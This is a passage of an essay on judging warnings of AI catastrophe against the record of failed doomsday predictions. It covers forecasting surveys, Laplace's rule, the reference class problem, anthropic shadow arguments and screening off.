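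Talk of AI risk could distract people even if everyone who engages in it is sincere. Chiang considered whether it was a deliberate ploy, but decided that the fears were probably genuine because Mark Zuckerberg, who had a great deal to gain from a distraction, was "pretty complacent about AI" in 2017. The institutes' funding is easier to document, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to apply for jobs there. To show that the money caused the worry, a critic would have to find people whose opinions changed after they were hired, or compare the institutes' staff with equally well-informed people who never took the money.

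### What AI debates owe to Christianity

Sankar's remark about a God-shaped hole concerns what believers want. Moynihan makes a different, historical argument in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024), which argues in detail that they have inherited religious ideas without noticing. Moynihan sees this inheritance both in people who want to slow AI down and in the "accelerationists" who want it to advance as fast as possible.

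The idea of perfection is part of the inheritance. The Greek words for "perfect", "end" and "die" are closely related, and the Neoplatonist philosophers taught that a mind becomes perfect only by losing everything that makes it a separate self. Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers applied the idea to the whole of history, which would reach its goal by leaving ordinary humanity behind. Christians disagreed about whether to hurry. Gregory of Nyssa warned in the fourth century against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection", while the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit tried to become divine by throwing off moral restraint. Moynihan calls the Brethren the spiritual accelerationists of their day. His modern example is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who came to believe that technology was building a planetary brain, and that its perfection would require the "evacuation" of the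 old mankind.

Moynihan also sees the influence of arguments about God's omnipotence. Some medieval theologians, first Muslims and later Franciscans such as William of Ockham, objected that a God constrained by reason would not be free. They imagined an agent who could do anything to matter or minds, and distinguished how God has chosen to act from everything he has the power to do. Moynihan compares this distinction to the one between an AI that is "aligned" with human values and one that is not. The hope that an aligned AI would answer every question and end all disagreement reminds him of the Christian millennium, a long age of happiness after ordinary history ends.

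He turns to a dispute between two German philosophers to decide what follows from these debts. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was Christian expectation in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had formed the idea from their own accumulating discoveries, after the apocalypse had repeatedly failed to arrive. Blumenberg also argued that Christianity had taught people to expect an answer to where all history was heading, and that when its own answer failed, they stretched the idea of progress to supply one. On his view, the idea of progress is sound but cannot answer that question.

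Moynihan sides with Blumenberg and makes much the same argument about existential risk. He insists that extinction is a modern idea, distinct from apocalypse, because an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe while extinction leaves a universe without morality. He says the religious echoes do not rule out AI presenting "extreme and existential risks". He is suspicious of the expectation that history has a perfect final state, because someone might then want to make that state permanent. He admits that he may have overreached in a similar way at the end of his 2020 book on human extinction.

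Most of Moynihan's evidence is similarity between texts written centuries apart. He does not show that any AI researcher got an idea from Ockham, and anyone who thinks about an agent of unlimited power could independently realize that it might not be kind. The inheritance is plausible for Western culture as a whole but unproven for particular arguments. Even if Moynihan is entirely right, much of what he distrusts is the hope of a perfect outcome, so his history gives more reason to doubt promises about AI than warnings. He was a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so a critic might say he had an interest in his conclusion, but anyone can check his distinction between apocalypse and extinction.

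### Surveys of belief in the end of the world

For *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 members of the public in the United States and Canada, according to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Nearly a third of the 1,409 people in the American sample said the world would end within their lifetime. The researchers also asked who or what would cause the end, and whether it was something to fear or welcome.

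According to Particle.news' *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America*, Americans who thought the end was near and human-caused saw more risk in economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological threats, and were more likely to support sweeping action against them. This fits the suspicion that some people are prone to apocalyptic thinking and see danger everywhere. But the causation could also run the other way, since someone who has read a lot about climate change or AI may conclude that human beings will soon end the world. The survey also covered members of the public, so a critic who wants to explain the views of AI researchers would have to survey those researchers and find out whether their apocalyptic outlook came before their worry about AI.

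Matthew Billet, who led the study, told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and leave nothing behind does not have that comfort. Apocalyptic beliefs also don't always make people more alarmed. Petrova (2026) writes in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that they influence whether people want to prevent a looming crisis or ignore it.

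### Sceptics and worried experts in the same room

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree about AI risk. Its report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, describes recruiting 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, discussing and forecasting, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

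The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly converged. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said that the arguments in the project were not what had changed their views.

The researchers considered several explanations for the disagreement and found that misunderstanding was not a good one, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. Both groups also expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically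 relevant thinking by 2100, with median credences of 90 per cent among sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned.

They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of very severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. These sceptics therefore thought an AI disaster was possible, and many considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

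The researchers traced much of the disagreement to wider outlooks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. There were also hints of social and psychological causes. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. The sceptics met deadlines more often, which may indicate conscientiousness, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. The researchers mention motivated reasoning as a possibility but did not measure it, and nothing they found suggests that it affected only one side.

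The study had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly, so the result may not hold for other people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, but the forecasts date from spring 2023, and the participants might give different ones today.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a separate exercise from 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. If fear or self-importance had made the experts bad forecasters in general, they should have done worse than the superforecasters. However, a bias about the year 2100 might not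 show up in predictions about the next three years.

### The symmetry test

One reader of the 2023 results argued that the concerned group have a stronger motive for their view than the superforecasters have for theirs. If the concerned group are right, they are among the most important people in history, and a story of salvation and damnation gives their lives meaning. Superforecasters, in this reader's view, lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent.

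That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the motives on either side, and sceptics could easily have motives too. Hanson says people are usually comforted by the thought that "it can't really happen", which would make them sceptics whether or not the danger was real. Andreessen invests in technology companies and Sankar's company sells AI software, so both could lose money if governments acted on the warnings. A forecaster known for sober judgement would be embarrassed if he predicted a catastrophe that never came, but nobody would be alive to criticise him if he failed to predict human extinction. Sceptics also use religious language. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a "creedal note" in Andreessen's manifesto for technology, where the phrase "we believe in evolution" appears twice.

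In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Alexander explains why lists like these settle nothing. People may favour colonising the Moon because they grew up on science fiction or because defence companies lobby for contracts, while others may oppose it because they dislike technology or have an inborn preference for forests and grassland. Critics can always find or invent a bias on the other side, and they are bad at judging which bias is larger. Alexander cites an experiment in which supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, meant to be neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other.

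The size of each bias matters because the two can cancel out. Imagine that the family below the dam think there is a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe, and two engineers then inspect it independently. One works for campaigners against dams, and condemns 90 per cent of unsafe dams but also 60 per cent of safe ones. The other works for the dam's owner, and passes 90 per cent of safe dams but also 60 per cent of unsafe ones. The first condemns this dam, which multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. The second passes it, which multiplies them by two-thirds, so the family's estimate is still 5 per cent.

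The family's credence would fall to about 2.6 per cent if the owner's engineer were less biased and passed only 30 per cent of unsafe dams, and rise to about 7 per cent if he were more biased and passed 85 per cent. In all three cases, a critic could truthfully tell the family that campaigners pay the first engineer and the owner pays the second. The family should end up more or less worried depending on how often each engineer is wrong.

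Alexander thinks mentioning a bias in public can still help in a few cases. It can tell people something surprising, such as that a drug's maker ran the study that found the drug works. The critic can also give a number, such as the share of social scientists who belong to one party, or point to a less biased source, such as a laboratory with no ties to the drug industry.

Less biased sources on AI risk are hard to find. Many of the people who know most about AI work for AI companies or for institutes funded by donors who worry about the risk. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they earned their reputation on questions whose answers could later be checked. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the superforecasters' record is weaker evidence on the question about which the two groups disagree most.

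## Using the record of past doomsday predictions

"They have always been wrong" is a claim about frequency, so a listener can use it to estimate how likely a new warning is to come true. Suppose a plant scientist warns that a new fungus will destroy most of the world's wheat within ten years and that hundreds of millions of people will starve. A listener who knows nothing about fungi finds a catalogue of 100 earlier warnings of worldwide disaster. All the deadlines have passed, and five of the warnings came true.

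A rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century gives him a starting point. If *s* out of *n* past cases turned out true, the credence that the next one will is:

**(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)**

Laplace's rule gives the wheat warning a probability of 6 ÷ 102, or about 6 per cent. The rule follows from Bayes' rule if the listener begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely and has no reason to think that some cases in the catalogue resemble the new one more than others do.

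If none of the 100 warnings had come true, the rule would give 1 ÷ 102, or about 1 per cent. It never gives zero, because a run of failures cannot show that success is impossible. The assumption about success rates favours prophets, since hardly anyone would think beforehand that a 90 per cent success rate was as likely as a 10 per cent one. A listener who starts with lower expectations should end with a lower figure, though the difference shrinks as the number of cases grows. The assumption that the cases are alike is a bigger problem.

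### Choosing the reference class

The wheat warning belongs to many classes, including warnings of worldwide disaster, warnings about crops, warnings by scientists and warnings with ten-year deadlines, and each class may have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated it with John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. If living there harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis, Smith has two correct statistics that support opposite decisions.

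Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major theory of probability faces this difficulty, though some philosophers thought it affected only people who define probability as frequency. Someone who thinks a probability is only a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about Smith to base the belief on. Hájek's answer is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Smith has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and the two do not contradict each other. That removes the paradox, but Smith still doesn't know which probability to use when deciding whether to go.

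The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but a narrower class has fewer members as well as more similar ones. The class of warnings about this particular fungus has only one member, and it is not yet known whether that warning was correct.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 warnings in the catalogue came from specialists who cited their own measurements, and that 4 of those came true, compared with 1 of the other 80. If the wheat scientist has measurements of her own, Laplace's rule now puts the chance that her warning comes true at 5 ÷ 22, or about 23 per cent. For any other warning, the chance is 2 ÷ 82, or about 2 per cent. The first figure is nearly ten times the second, although both come from the same catalogue with the same five successes.

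The listener needs a reason for dividing the catalogue this way other than liking the answer. He has one, because a person who measures a fungus is responding to the present condition of the thing that would cause the disaster. If he can't decide between the whole catalogue and the specialists, he could weight them equally, which gives about 14 per cent, or say that his credence lies between 6 and 23 per cent.

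Insurers make predictions about thousands of people, so they can check which ways of grouping them work. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. Warnings of worldwide catastrophe are too rare and too varied for insurers' method to work on them.

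A small class can also make a risk look too high. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how twelve American soldiers fell ill with a new strain of swine flu in January 1976, and one died. As far as officials knew, every new flu strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. If officials had known of three earlier strains, all of which had caused epidemics, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of another epidemic at 4/5, leaving a one in five chance that the next strain would die out.

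#### Three classes with different records

Religious predictions of the end have the worst record. Daily Friend's *How climate alarmists fuel climate denial* (2021) cites a Wikipedia list of 53 predicted dates for the Second Coming of Christ, 48 of which had passed. Since none of the 48 predictions came true, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 2 per cent chance of being right. But the 48 may not be independent. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ by 21 March 1844, then by 18 April, then on 22 October, and the later two dates were attempts to save the original calculation. If the 48 predictions came from only 20 independent sources, the rule would give between 4 and 5 per cent.

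Warnings that many experts support form a more favourable reference class. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post that replies to people who call AI researchers doomsday prophets, includes Will Petillo's tally of four such warnings. He scores overpopulation as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that international efforts averted or reduced. Three out of four gives 67 per cent by Laplace's rule. Counting only worldwide disasters that happened gives none out of four, or 17 per cent. Petillo says that he was working from memory and that his scoring is subjective. With so few cases, both percentages also depend heavily on the rule's starting assumption.

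Critics of fears about new technologies usually cite the general record of technological forecasting. In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard calls that record "wretched" and uses it against Elon Musk's 2017 warning about AI. His best example is a 1937 report for President Roosevelt that failed to anticipate nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers, although scientists already had the basis for nearly all of them.

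This is good evidence that people are bad at forecasting technology, but the report's errors are omissions. It missed inventions that were later built, including one that could destroy cities, and it raised no alarms about inventions that never came. A record like that should make a listener distrust all confident forecasts, including reassuring ones. Howard made a reassuring forecast when he wrote that AI would remain tailored to specific tasks because the market demanded it. Companies have since released general-purpose AI systems that hundreds of millions of people use.

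Old cases also differ from new ones because technology has become more destructive. *Memetic Judo #1* credits Connor Leahy, who campaigns for limits on AI, with the idea of a technology's "blast radius", the area it can devastate through malice or accident. This area has grown from the club to the nuclear arsenal, and Leahy expects it to cover the whole Earth eventually. The trend might stop before then, but the record of warnings about less powerful machines is still weak evidence about machines that could destroy a city.

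One commenter on the post put AI catastrophe in a different class, that of inventions that work as promised. He argued that inventors have always exaggerated and that machines tend to break down when run at full power. A machine would have to work astonishingly well to defeat humanity, so he thought this record made AI catastrophe unlikely. He used the same kind of reasoning as Leahy but reached the opposite conclusion.

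### Counting hits as well as misses

Many people who appeal to the record mention only one case. In a social media thread, someone wrote that kings and queens had once feared coffee, which everyone now knows is safe, and suggested that AI would be safe too. Scott Alexander called this argument the "coffeepocalypse" and compared it to arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

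Alexander tried several ways to make the argument work. It might mean that most technologies turn out well, but people make the same argument about overpopulation, which is not a technology. It might mean that the world has never ended, but most of the examples concern disasters that would have left survivors, and such disasters have happened. It might only be a reminder that worried people can be wrong, but hardly anyone had denied that.

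How much one example proves depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose a listener wonders whether 90 per cent of warnings are false or only 50 per cent. If he picks one at random from a complete catalogue and it is false, the likelihood ratio in favour of the 90 per cent figure is 90 ÷ 50, or 1.8. If a speaker went looking for a false alarm, as in the coffee thread, she would have found one in either case, so the ratio is 1.

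A better defence is that the speaker may expect listeners to know of many false alarms already, and may mention coffee only to bring the rest to mind. Alexander considers this version, and mentions the panics over marijuana and violent video games as cases listeners might recall. On this reading, the speaker is using the example to propose a reference class, not as evidence. If most warnings in that class were false, a low starting credence is right, and the tobacco warning doesn't refute the rule because the rule is only that such warnings are usually false. Starting with low credence is also practical, because people hear far more warnings than they can investigate. Someone who ignored all 100 warnings in the catalogue would have been right 95 times.

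Alexander replies that people have also ignored real dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before the First World War. Anyone who cites false alarms therefore needs to show that they are more common than ignored dangers, which he thinks nobody has done and perhaps nobody could. He admits that this standard would rule out most public argument, including one he had liked from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Russell's argument also relies on a single case, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

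Alexander is right to ask for a count, but someone who has heard a warning wants to know how often warnings come true, and his comparison doesn't quite measure that. A disaster that nobody predicted doesn't help answer the question, although it does show that the absence of a warning doesn't guarantee safety. Alexander's other examples of mass death include the Black Death and AIDS, and probably nobody predicted either far enough ahead for the prediction to count.

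Some of the ignored dangers did come with warnings. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* traces reports of radiation injuries to 1896, a credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and one about CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. The second volume, published in 2013, has a chapter on lead in petrol. These warnings were right, but they can't be used to estimate a base rate. The editors of the first volume chose fourteen hazards to show what happens when governments act too late, so they were bound to find good warnings, just as the coffee thread's writer was bound to find a bad one.

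#### A count of alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner came closer to a proper count. They searched for cases where critics said regulators had acted on a danger that didn't exist, and found 88, most of them in a handful of books. They counted a case as a false alarm if a government had imposed some measure and later science gave high confidence (at least 67 per cent) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Only four qualified: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight.

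About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Critics had called acid rain harmless, for instance, but an American government programme reported in 1996 that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. Most of the rest were alarms that led to no regulation, or cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks.

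Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings ignored too long. Their definition of a false alarm suits a study of over-regulation, but it is too narrow for estimating how often warnings are true, because it leaves out some warnings that should count as false. One is the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies failed to find this link, but the definition excludes it because no government restricted the vaccine. Another is a scare about coffee and pancreatic cancer.

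A third of the supposed false alarms on the list, which was drawn mainly from books by critics of regulation, proved real. Even if all the others are counted as false, that is a far better record than the prophets have. But most of those warnings concerned a particular chemical, food or medicine, so they are weak evidence of how often predictions of civilisation's collapse are right.

#### Warnings that people acted on, and warnings with a probability

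Scientists more often than prophets warn that something will happen unless people act. If people do act and it doesn't happen, that doesn't show the warning was wrong. Suppose governments acted on 10 of the 95 warnings counted as failures in the catalogue, and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The number of correct warnings could then be anywhere from 5 to 15, and Laplace's rule would give the wheat warning a probability of between 6 and 16 per cent.

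Looking at people who took no precautions can sometimes show whether a predicted disaster was prevented or was never likely. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that old software would fail because it stored years as two digits. Businesses and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. But little went wrong for many small firms that had done nothing, which suggests that the more extreme predictions were exaggerated, unless suppliers had already fixed those firms' software. No such comparison is possible for the ozone layer, which the whole planet shares, so the case that cutting CFC use prevented serious damage rests on measurements and chemistry.

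Warnings that state a probability need separate treatment. If ten people each warn of a different disaster and give it a 10 per cent chance, they should expect about one disaster, and the nine who saw nothing happen were not mistaken. A critic who reads "might" as "will" will count far too many failures. The warnings that reach the most people may also be the ones that omit the uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that scientists mentioned uncertainty much more often than non-scientists did, but that forecasts which mentioned it had a smaller presence online.

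### What survivors can observe

If the wheat scientist is right, survivors can add her success to the catalogue, but nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. A catalogue of extinction prophecies can therefore contain only failures. People in every century would have found only failures in it, no matter how dangerous their world was, so the failures seem to prove nothing.

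*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes a similar argument about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate these dangers from how often they have struck in the past, but nobody could observe a history that contains no observers. Ćirković and his colleagues call the set of such histories the *anthropic shadow*, and claim that it leads scientists to underestimate the risk of any event that tends to destroy observers.

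In their example, a supervolcano has a 1 in 2 chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving an eruption. Among 100 such planets, an average of 50 would have an eruption in one period, and people would survive on 5 of those. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, 5 of which have an eruption in their records. The survivors would therefore see an eruption rate of 1 in 11, when the true rate is 1 in 2, or 5.5 times higher.

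Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that people should multiply their own records by 5.5. The calculation starts from a known chance and works out what survivors will see. Someone with a geological record has to infer the chance from the record, and also has to include the fact that life survived as evidence.

Suppose a planet's inhabitants look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, a rate of 1 in 11. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 or 1 in 2.

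- If the chance were 1 in 2, life would have had about one chance in 500,000 of lasting 22 periods. If it were 1 in 11, life would have had about a 15 per cent chance. Survival favours the lower figure by a ratio of about 79,000.
- Among planets where life did last, two eruptions are typical if the chance is 1 in 2, and unusually many if it is 1 in 11. The number of eruptions therefore favours the higher figure, by a ratio of about 15.
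- Dividing 79,000 by 15 gives a ratio of just over 5,000 in favour of the lower figure.

Someone who tossed a coin 22 times and got two heads would reach exactly the same ratio when comparing a 1 in 11 chance of heads with a 1 in 2 chance. The shadow makes no difference in the end. Thomas thinks Ćirković and his colleagues noticed the effect of the eruption count but overlooked the effect of survival.

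The idea of a shadow owes much of its appeal to a comparison with survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their having avoided fatal heart attacks is little evidence about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. But if he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, that would be excellent evidence. Thomas uses these two cases to show that a good outcome can be informative even if a bad one could not have been observed.

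Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety and knows everything its inhabitants know about their history. She could have seen life there end, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she clearly should conclude that eruptions are rare. An Earthling has the same information, plus the fact that he is the Earthling. Thomas cannot see how the Earthling could learn anything about volcanoes from this extra fact.

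The most disputable step is the earlier claim that the Martian herself should reason about eruptions as she would about a coin. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and some philosophers think that a person's own existence, or position among all the people who ever live, is evidence about that number. On some versions of this view, ordinary reasoning about chances needs a correction whenever the outcome changes the population. Thomas expects others to disagree, but he would rather keep the ordinary reasoning and give up the correction, since otherwise even a coin toss could require a theory of how many people there will ever be.

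Thomas's argument, applied to prophets, makes the record count as some evidence again. Suppose 50 extinction prophecies have passed their dates. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being right, humanity would have survived all 50 with a probability of about 0.5 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, that probability would be about 95 per cent. These figures are irrelevant on the selection argument, because anyone counting the failed prophecies must have survived them. On Thomas's view, they favour the lower chance by a ratio of about 185 to 1, and a listener who began by thinking the two chances equally likely should end up more than 99 per cent confident in the lower one.

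However, survival is evidence only about dangers people have already lived through. Thomas discusses an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall that if the yearly chance of natural extinction were as high as 7 in 100,000, humans would have had about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years. The estimate excludes man-made dangers. Nuclear weapons did not exist for nearly all of that time, so humanity's survival through it cannot show that they are safe.

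#### False alarms leave witnesses

Failed doomsday dates provide another kind of evidence, which does not depend on who is right about the anthropic shadow. A *false-positive rate* is how often a method says yes when the true answer is no. Measuring this rate for a doomsday prophet requires looking at times when the world did not end, which survivors can do. They can't measure how often the prophet would raise the alarm if the end really were coming.

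The likelihood ratio of a warning is the chance that it would be given if the danger were real, divided by the chance that it would be given if the danger were not. The first chance cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the false-positive rate limits how much a warning can prove. A preacher who has announced the end in nine of the last ten years has a false-positive rate of 90 per cent, so his next announcement has a likelihood ratio of at most 100 ÷ 90, or about 1.1. For an observatory that had raised the alarm in only 1 of the last 100 years, the maximum would be 100. This maximum does not show that the observatory is reliable, because it might also stay silent when an asteroid really was coming.

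The American radio preacher Harold Camping suggested that the world might end in September 1994. He later announced, as beyond doubt, that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011 and the end of the world on 21 October. The failure of his earlier dates gave listeners enough reason to doubt the last one, without any theory of anthropic shadows. But his record does not automatically count against people who use other methods, so a critic who wants to apply it to the wheat scientist has to show that she works as he did.

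### Required and optional features

After choosing a class of past predictions and counting its cases, a listener may want to lower his credence in the new warning again because it sounds so much like the old ones. Whether he should depends on which features the warnings share.

The wheat scientist says that hundreds of millions of lives are at stake, that there is little time, that people must change their plans, and that the future will be unlike the past. All 100 warnings in the catalogue had these features too, including the 5 that came true, because nobody can warn of an imminent worldwide disaster without them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100 per cent ÷ 100 per cent, or 1, so the features do not change the 6 per cent estimate. The listener had already taken them into account by choosing this catalogue over one of weather forecasts.

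The size of the predicted disaster could still matter when choosing the reference class. Larger disasters are rarer, so a prediction of human extinction should start with a lower probability than a prediction of a terrible famine. That is a reason to use a catalogue of predictions of similarly large disasters, if one exists, but not to lower the probability afterwards because the prediction sounds extreme.

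A true warning could easily do without other features, such as revealed dates. An astronomer who has tracked an asteroid can name the minute of impact, so a precise date isn't suspicious in itself. But Camping got his date from the Bible, and nobody has shown that calculations from scripture are more likely to point to a year when the world is about to end than to any other. One comment on *Memetic Judo #1* calls this the main difference between religious and technological predictions, because anyone can examine the evidence for the technological ones.

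True warnings can also promise that only some people will be saved. An engineer who says a dam is about to burst is saying that those who listen will live and those who stay will drown, but the listeners will live because they will be on higher ground. A prophecy that people will be saved by their loyalty to the prophet gives him a reason to make it whether or not it is true, so prophecies of this kind are probably more common among false warnings than true ones.

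A third optional feature is immunity to refutation. When 21 May 2011 passed quietly, Camping said that an invisible judgement had taken place and kept to his October date. A forecaster who changes her date can look much like him, so the listener should ask why she changed it. If the wheat scientist extends her deadline because field trials show the fungus spreading more slowly, she is responding to evidence. Extending it only because the old one has passed would show that the deadline never depended on the fungus.

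Suppose the listener finds in the catalogue that the people behind 76 of the 95 false warnings (80 per cent) refused to say what would change their minds, as did the person behind 1 of the 5 true ones (20 per cent). The likelihood ratio for a refusal is then 20 ÷ 80, or 1/4. If the wheat scientist also refuses, the odds that she is right fall from 6:96 to 1.5:96, and the listener's credence falls from about 6 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. If she says which field results would prove her wrong, the ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, and his credence rises to 20 per cent. People who use resemblance only to lower their credence forget that the absence of bad signs should raise it.

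A ratio based on only five true warnings is unreliable. If two of the five people had refused, the ratio would be 1/2 and the credence about 3 per cent. Multiplying ratios for several features is riskier still. Suppose revealed dates and a saved elect also have ratios of 1/4. Treating all three features as independent gives a combined ratio of 1/64 and lowers the credence in the wheat warning to 0.1 per cent. But sects that read dates in scripture often also expect to be saved and explain away their failures. If the three features always occurred together, the second and third would add no evidence, and the correct credence would still be 1.5 per cent.

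The choice of class also affects this step. If the wheat scientist belongs with the 20 specialists, she starts at 23 per cent, and a ratio of 1/4 for refusing to name a test would lower that to about 7 per cent. But the listener can't take that ratio from the whole catalogue, because specialists who work from measurements may seldom refuse, which could be part of the reason they do better. He needs to count how many of the 4 specialists who were right refused, and how many of the 16 who were wrong. With so few cases, he would probably learn more by asking to see her measurements.

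## Deciding when the argument's own content makes the resemblance irrelevant

Suppose the wheat scientist gives the listener her measurements and he spends a week reading them. Until then, he could judge her warning only by the record of similar warnings. Now he has to decide whether its resemblance to failed prophecies should still count.

Let H be the claim that the fungus will destroy most of the world's wheat, R the fact that the warning resembles failed prophecies, and E the scientist's evidence. E *screens off* R from H when:

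**P(H given E and R) = P(H given E)**

Someone who knows the evidence (E) would then have no reason to change their credence on learning about the resemblance (R). The definition is only of interest if R gives people who do not know E a reason to change their credence, since otherwise E has nothing to screen off.

The term comes from Hans Reichenbach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2012), he set out the idea in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, to explain why some events tend to happen together when neither causes the other. For example, two lamps may often go out at the same moment because they share a fuse. To someone who doesn't know about the fuse, one dark lamp is a sign that the other is dark too. Someone who knows that the fuse has blown learns nothing more about the second lamp by looking at the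 first.

The same thing happens when one event leads to another through a third. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night and, while running, makes the pavement slippery 90 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should be 9 per cent confident that the pavement is slippery. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should be 90 per cent confident whatever the hour, because the hour mattered only as evidence of whether the sprinkler was on.

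Resemblance to a prophecy may be a clue of the same kind. People who announce the end of the world seldom have good evidence, so a listener can guess that the evidence for an apocalyptic warning is weak. If weak evidence is the only reason such warnings tend to be false, he no longer needs to guess once he has examined the evidence.

### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky applied the idea to experts. In his example, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and another from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Arthur gives Barry's claim a credence of 90 per cent and Charles's 10 per cent. He then asks both for a full technical case. The two cases are equally good, and he checks their references and finds them accurate. Barry's reputation should now give his claim little or no advantage.

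When one person's argument is much better than another's, learning that they have the same credentials should barely reduce the difference in how much we believe them. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a true claim tends to produce evidence, which in turn convinces experts. An expert's belief therefore suggests that such evidence exists, but it matters much less to a listener who has already seen that evidence.

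Yudkowsky says this holds only if Arthur understands the technical arguments and the speakers have told him everything that convinced them. An early commenter on the post doubted that the second condition is often met, because the arguments people present are often a small part of what persuaded them. Yudkowsky also concedes that authority always has some value, because a leading expert is more likely to know of any opposing evidence and may judge a step in the reasoning by an intuition that took thirty years to acquire. In a comment, he says his advice doesn't apply to global warming, because there are so many observations that a layman who checked them himself would do worse than one who tried to work out which authority to trust.

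These limits apply to resemblance as well as authority, although resemblance is a reason to distrust a speaker rather than trust her. A listener who can't follow the wheat scientist's statistics, or who suspects that she has left something out, can still treat the fact that she sounds like a prophet as some reason to doubt her.

### When the screening is complete

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, opens with an apocalyptic possibility. In 1945, as physicists prepared to test the first atomic bomb, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen atoms can fuse and release energy, so physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could be confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward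 and fairly well understood. Anyone who had followed the calculation no longer needed to consider the record of doomsday prophets, even if the result had been alarming.

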